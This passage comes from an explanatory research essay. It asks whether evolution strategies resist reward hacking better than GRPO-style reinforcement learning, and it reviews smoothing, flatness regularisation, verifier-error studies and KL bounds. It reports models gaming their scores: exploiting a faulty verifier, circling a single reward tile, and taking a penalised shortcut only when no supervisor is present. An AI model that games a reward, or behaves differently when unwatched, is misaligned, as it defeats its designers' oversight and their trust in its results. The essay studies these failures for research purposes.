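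The effect depends on the size of σ. Lehman and colleagues also tested landscapes with only two weights, including one where the score rises towards a peak but a small hole at the top scores zero. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy put θ in the middle of the hole, because most of the surrounding cloud scored well. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as a method that follows the slope of the raw score does. Smoothing can therefore also hide a fault that affects only the network at θ and its closest neighbours, which matters because designers normally use the network at θ.

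*Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) shows that when the score is a smooth function of the weights and σ is small, the slopes of the smoothed and raw objectives differ by an amount of order σ², so halving σ removes about three quarters of the difference. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the two methods' updates converge as the population grows. That result is compatible with a difference between the objectives, because its finite-difference method uses perturbations as wide as the evolution strategy's and both methods therefore follow the smoothed objective. Any protection against reward hacking would come from the width of the noise.

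Step 2 is an assumption about exploits, and the humanoid experiment doesn't test it. The experiment measured robustness to changes in the weights, and a policy that exploits its score can also be robust to those changes.

### Narrow and broad exploits

In one dimension, smoothing leaves a bell-shaped peak of width w with a fraction w/√(w² + σ²) of its height, so it lowers narrow exploits the most. Suppose an exploit scores 3 and an honest solution of width 3σ scores 2. Without smoothing, the exploit scores higher whatever its width. The table shows both scores after smoothing, for exploits of different widths.

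| Solution | Width | Height before smoothing | Height after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.1σ | 3 | 0.30 |
| Exploit | σ | 3 | 2.12 |
| Exploit | 3σ | 3 | 2.85 |
| Honest solution | 3σ | 2 | 1.90 |

Smoothing almost eliminates the narrowest exploit, and the honest solution scores much higher. But any exploit wider than about 0.82σ still scores higher than the honest solution. A narrow exploit could be a particular string of symbols that works only with precisely set weights. A broad one could be a general habit that the scorer overrates, such as padding answers or agreeing with the user. Such a habit would probably survive small changes to the weights.

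In a real network, the effect of smoothing depends on the number of directions as well as the width. If an exploit has a width of 3σ in each of k directions, smoothing multiplies its height by 0.949 per direction. With ten such directions, its height falls from 3 to 1.77, and with 100 it falls to 0.015. An intended solution with the same width in 100 directions shrinks by the same factor. Smoothing therefore favours whichever solution still works after more changes to its weights, and that may be the exploit if it is simpler than the intended behaviour. The evolution strategy that learned the Q\*bert bug shows that smoothing does not remove every exploit.

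Researchers could easily test step 2 directly by adding noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of the GRPO models that learned to write nonsense, then counting how many perturbed copies still write nonsense. Qiu and colleagues say there is no direct evidence yet for their smoothing explanation.

### Flat regions in reinforcement learning

RL researchers have tried to get a similar effect by steering training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives a theoretical link between how flat the region around the final solution is and how accurate the reward model is there. The paper uses gradient regularisation, which discourages solutions with large gradients. This improved the win rate of a model's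 answers as judged by GPT, and stopped a model from exploiting a language-model judge on mathematics tasks. These results support step 2, because they suggest that reward models make larger errors where the landscape is steep.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that flatness only delayed hacking. They trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts, and measured the true reward by testing it without the loophole. With ordinary RL, the proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps.

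| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Deng and colleagues' method (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose near neighbours also do well, so it is the method in this comparison most similar to an evolution strategy's smoothing. It appeared to offer considerable protection after one pass but offered none after two. Deng and colleagues' own method worked better by restricting updates to directions learned from brief training on clean data, but designers need such data to use it. The researchers describe the study as preliminary.

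The two sets of results are compatible if the exploits differed in width. When a loophole appears in many prompts, training could reward a general habit of looking for it, and many nearby networks could share that habit. Neither study measured the width of an exploit or trained with an evolution strategy, so the comparison with Qiu and colleagues' experiment is indirect.

### Exploits that are easy to find

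Both arguments assume that exploits are rare, either among sampled actions or among neighbouring networks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which exploits were common from the start. After one model was fine-tuned on examples, the test accepted 69.5% of its answers but only 30.5% were correct, so exploits made up 56.2% of the accepted answers. Twenty rounds of GRPO, with only 320 sampled answers across all rounds, raised that share to 97.8%. By then the test accepted 99.4% of all answers, but only 2.2% were correct. All five random seeds showed the same pattern.

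An evolution strategy would probably have done much the same. If hacks already make up more than half of the central model's accepted answers, most of its perturbed copies will hack too, and the copies that hack more often will tend to get higher scores. Averaging over the copies does not reverse that advantage.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied a similar problem in small grid worlds. They used GRPO to train Qwen models with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The models learned from an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. In one boat race, the aim was to complete laps, but agents earned points for entering tiles marked with arrows. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-weight models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

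In another grid, taking a shortcut loses the agent points only if a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to always avoid the shortcut, but the 14-billion-weight model got an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

Çağatan and Zhao describe these as failures of exploration. The models found a rewarding strategy immediately and never tried the safe one. Assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore and showing it more of its past actions did not help. A small bonus for randomness in its choice of tokens did not help either, and a bonus ten times as large made its output incoherent. They conclude that the agent needs to commit to a different route for many steps, and that choosing individual tokens more randomly doesn't make it do so.

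Noise in the weights might improve exploration, because a perturbed copy keeps the same altered tendencies for a whole episode. But better exploration would not have fixed these rewards. A much larger Qwen model completed laps in the boat race without any training and got a hidden reward of 48, but its observed reward was only 24, barely above the 22 from stepping on and off one tile. Even a method that found both strategies would have gained little observed reward by choosing the laps. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more than the safe route. The study did not include an evolution strategy, so it did not test whether weight noise changes the outcome.

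### Distance from the original model

The evolution strategy's low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment might seem to be evidence of safety in itself. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains why it isn't enough. If the score's error always lies within a range of width M, a model at KL divergence d from the original can increase the average overestimate by at most

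M√(d/2).

This limits how much worse the error can get, but it doesn't determine which of two models has the larger error. In Wahi's counterexample, a model chooses among three worthless outputs. The proxy correctly scores two of them 0 but scores the third 1. The original model chooses each output a third of the time, so the proxy overrates its outputs by 0.33 on average.

| Model | Probability of the overrated output | KL divergence | Average overestimate | Greatest increase the bound allows |
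|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Farther | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Nearer | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The farther model has moved away from the exploit, while the nearer one has moved towards it, so the direction of a change can matter more than its size. Ranking the models by distance in weight space works no better, because evolution strategies move the weights much further than GRPO does.

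Wahi also calculated what happens when a search can change behaviour only in a limited way. With five possible outputs, the original model had an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrated two rare outputs, the limited search reached a true reward of 0.60, while a more flexible search reached 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as optimisation continued. When the proxy overrated the most common output, even the limited search fell to 0.04, so the limits helped only when the exploit was hard to reach. The calculation concerns training weights, choosing among sampled answers and rewriting prompts. It doesn't compare evolution strategies with RL, but it suggests that any such comparison will depend on which outputs the proxy scores wrongly.

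### The same reward can create different incentives

The result of a comparison can also depend on which method the reward suits. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, compared an evolution strategy with PPO on simulated robots. They found that reward functions tuned for RL don't necessarily work for evolution strategies, and vice versa. The evolution strategy could improve dramatically with a suitable reward. They concluded that earlier comparisons were biased towards one class of method or the other.

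A hypothetical example shows how discounting could affect a judgement about hacking. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright and 2 more for each step it moves forward. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points, while a hurried walk that ends in a fall after 200 steps earns 600, so an evolution strategy that scores whole episodes favors standing still. Many RL methods discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, standing still is worth about 100 points and the hurried walk about 260, so RL favors walking. Designers who wanted a walking robot would say that only the evolution strategy had hacked the reward. With a smaller bonus for staying upright, both methods might produce a robot that walks.

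In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) chose not to compare their evolution strategy with PPO because they had designed the reward for the evolution strategy. They argue that a fair comparison needs a reward designed for each method. Using separate rewards is harder in a study of hacking, because changing the reward may also remove the exploit. A practical alternative is to test both methods on several rewards with known flaws, tune each method's settings on separate tasks, and report every run, including those in which hacking occurs.

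A brief literature search in October 2026 found no independent replication of the conciseness experiment. Hoy and colleagues came closest in one respect, because they switched off GRPO's KL penalty for a cleaner comparison with an evolution strategy. But they trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic puzzles, where the reward is harder to hack than one based on length alone.

Korotyshova and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models are closer to the usual conditions for reward hacking, and they show no clear advantage for evolution. Answers grew longer under both methods, and the evolutionary method's higher predicted rating was not confirmed when GPT-4o compared the answers. The evolutionary method changes only a small set of numbers in the model, so evolution strategies that change all the weights might behave differently.
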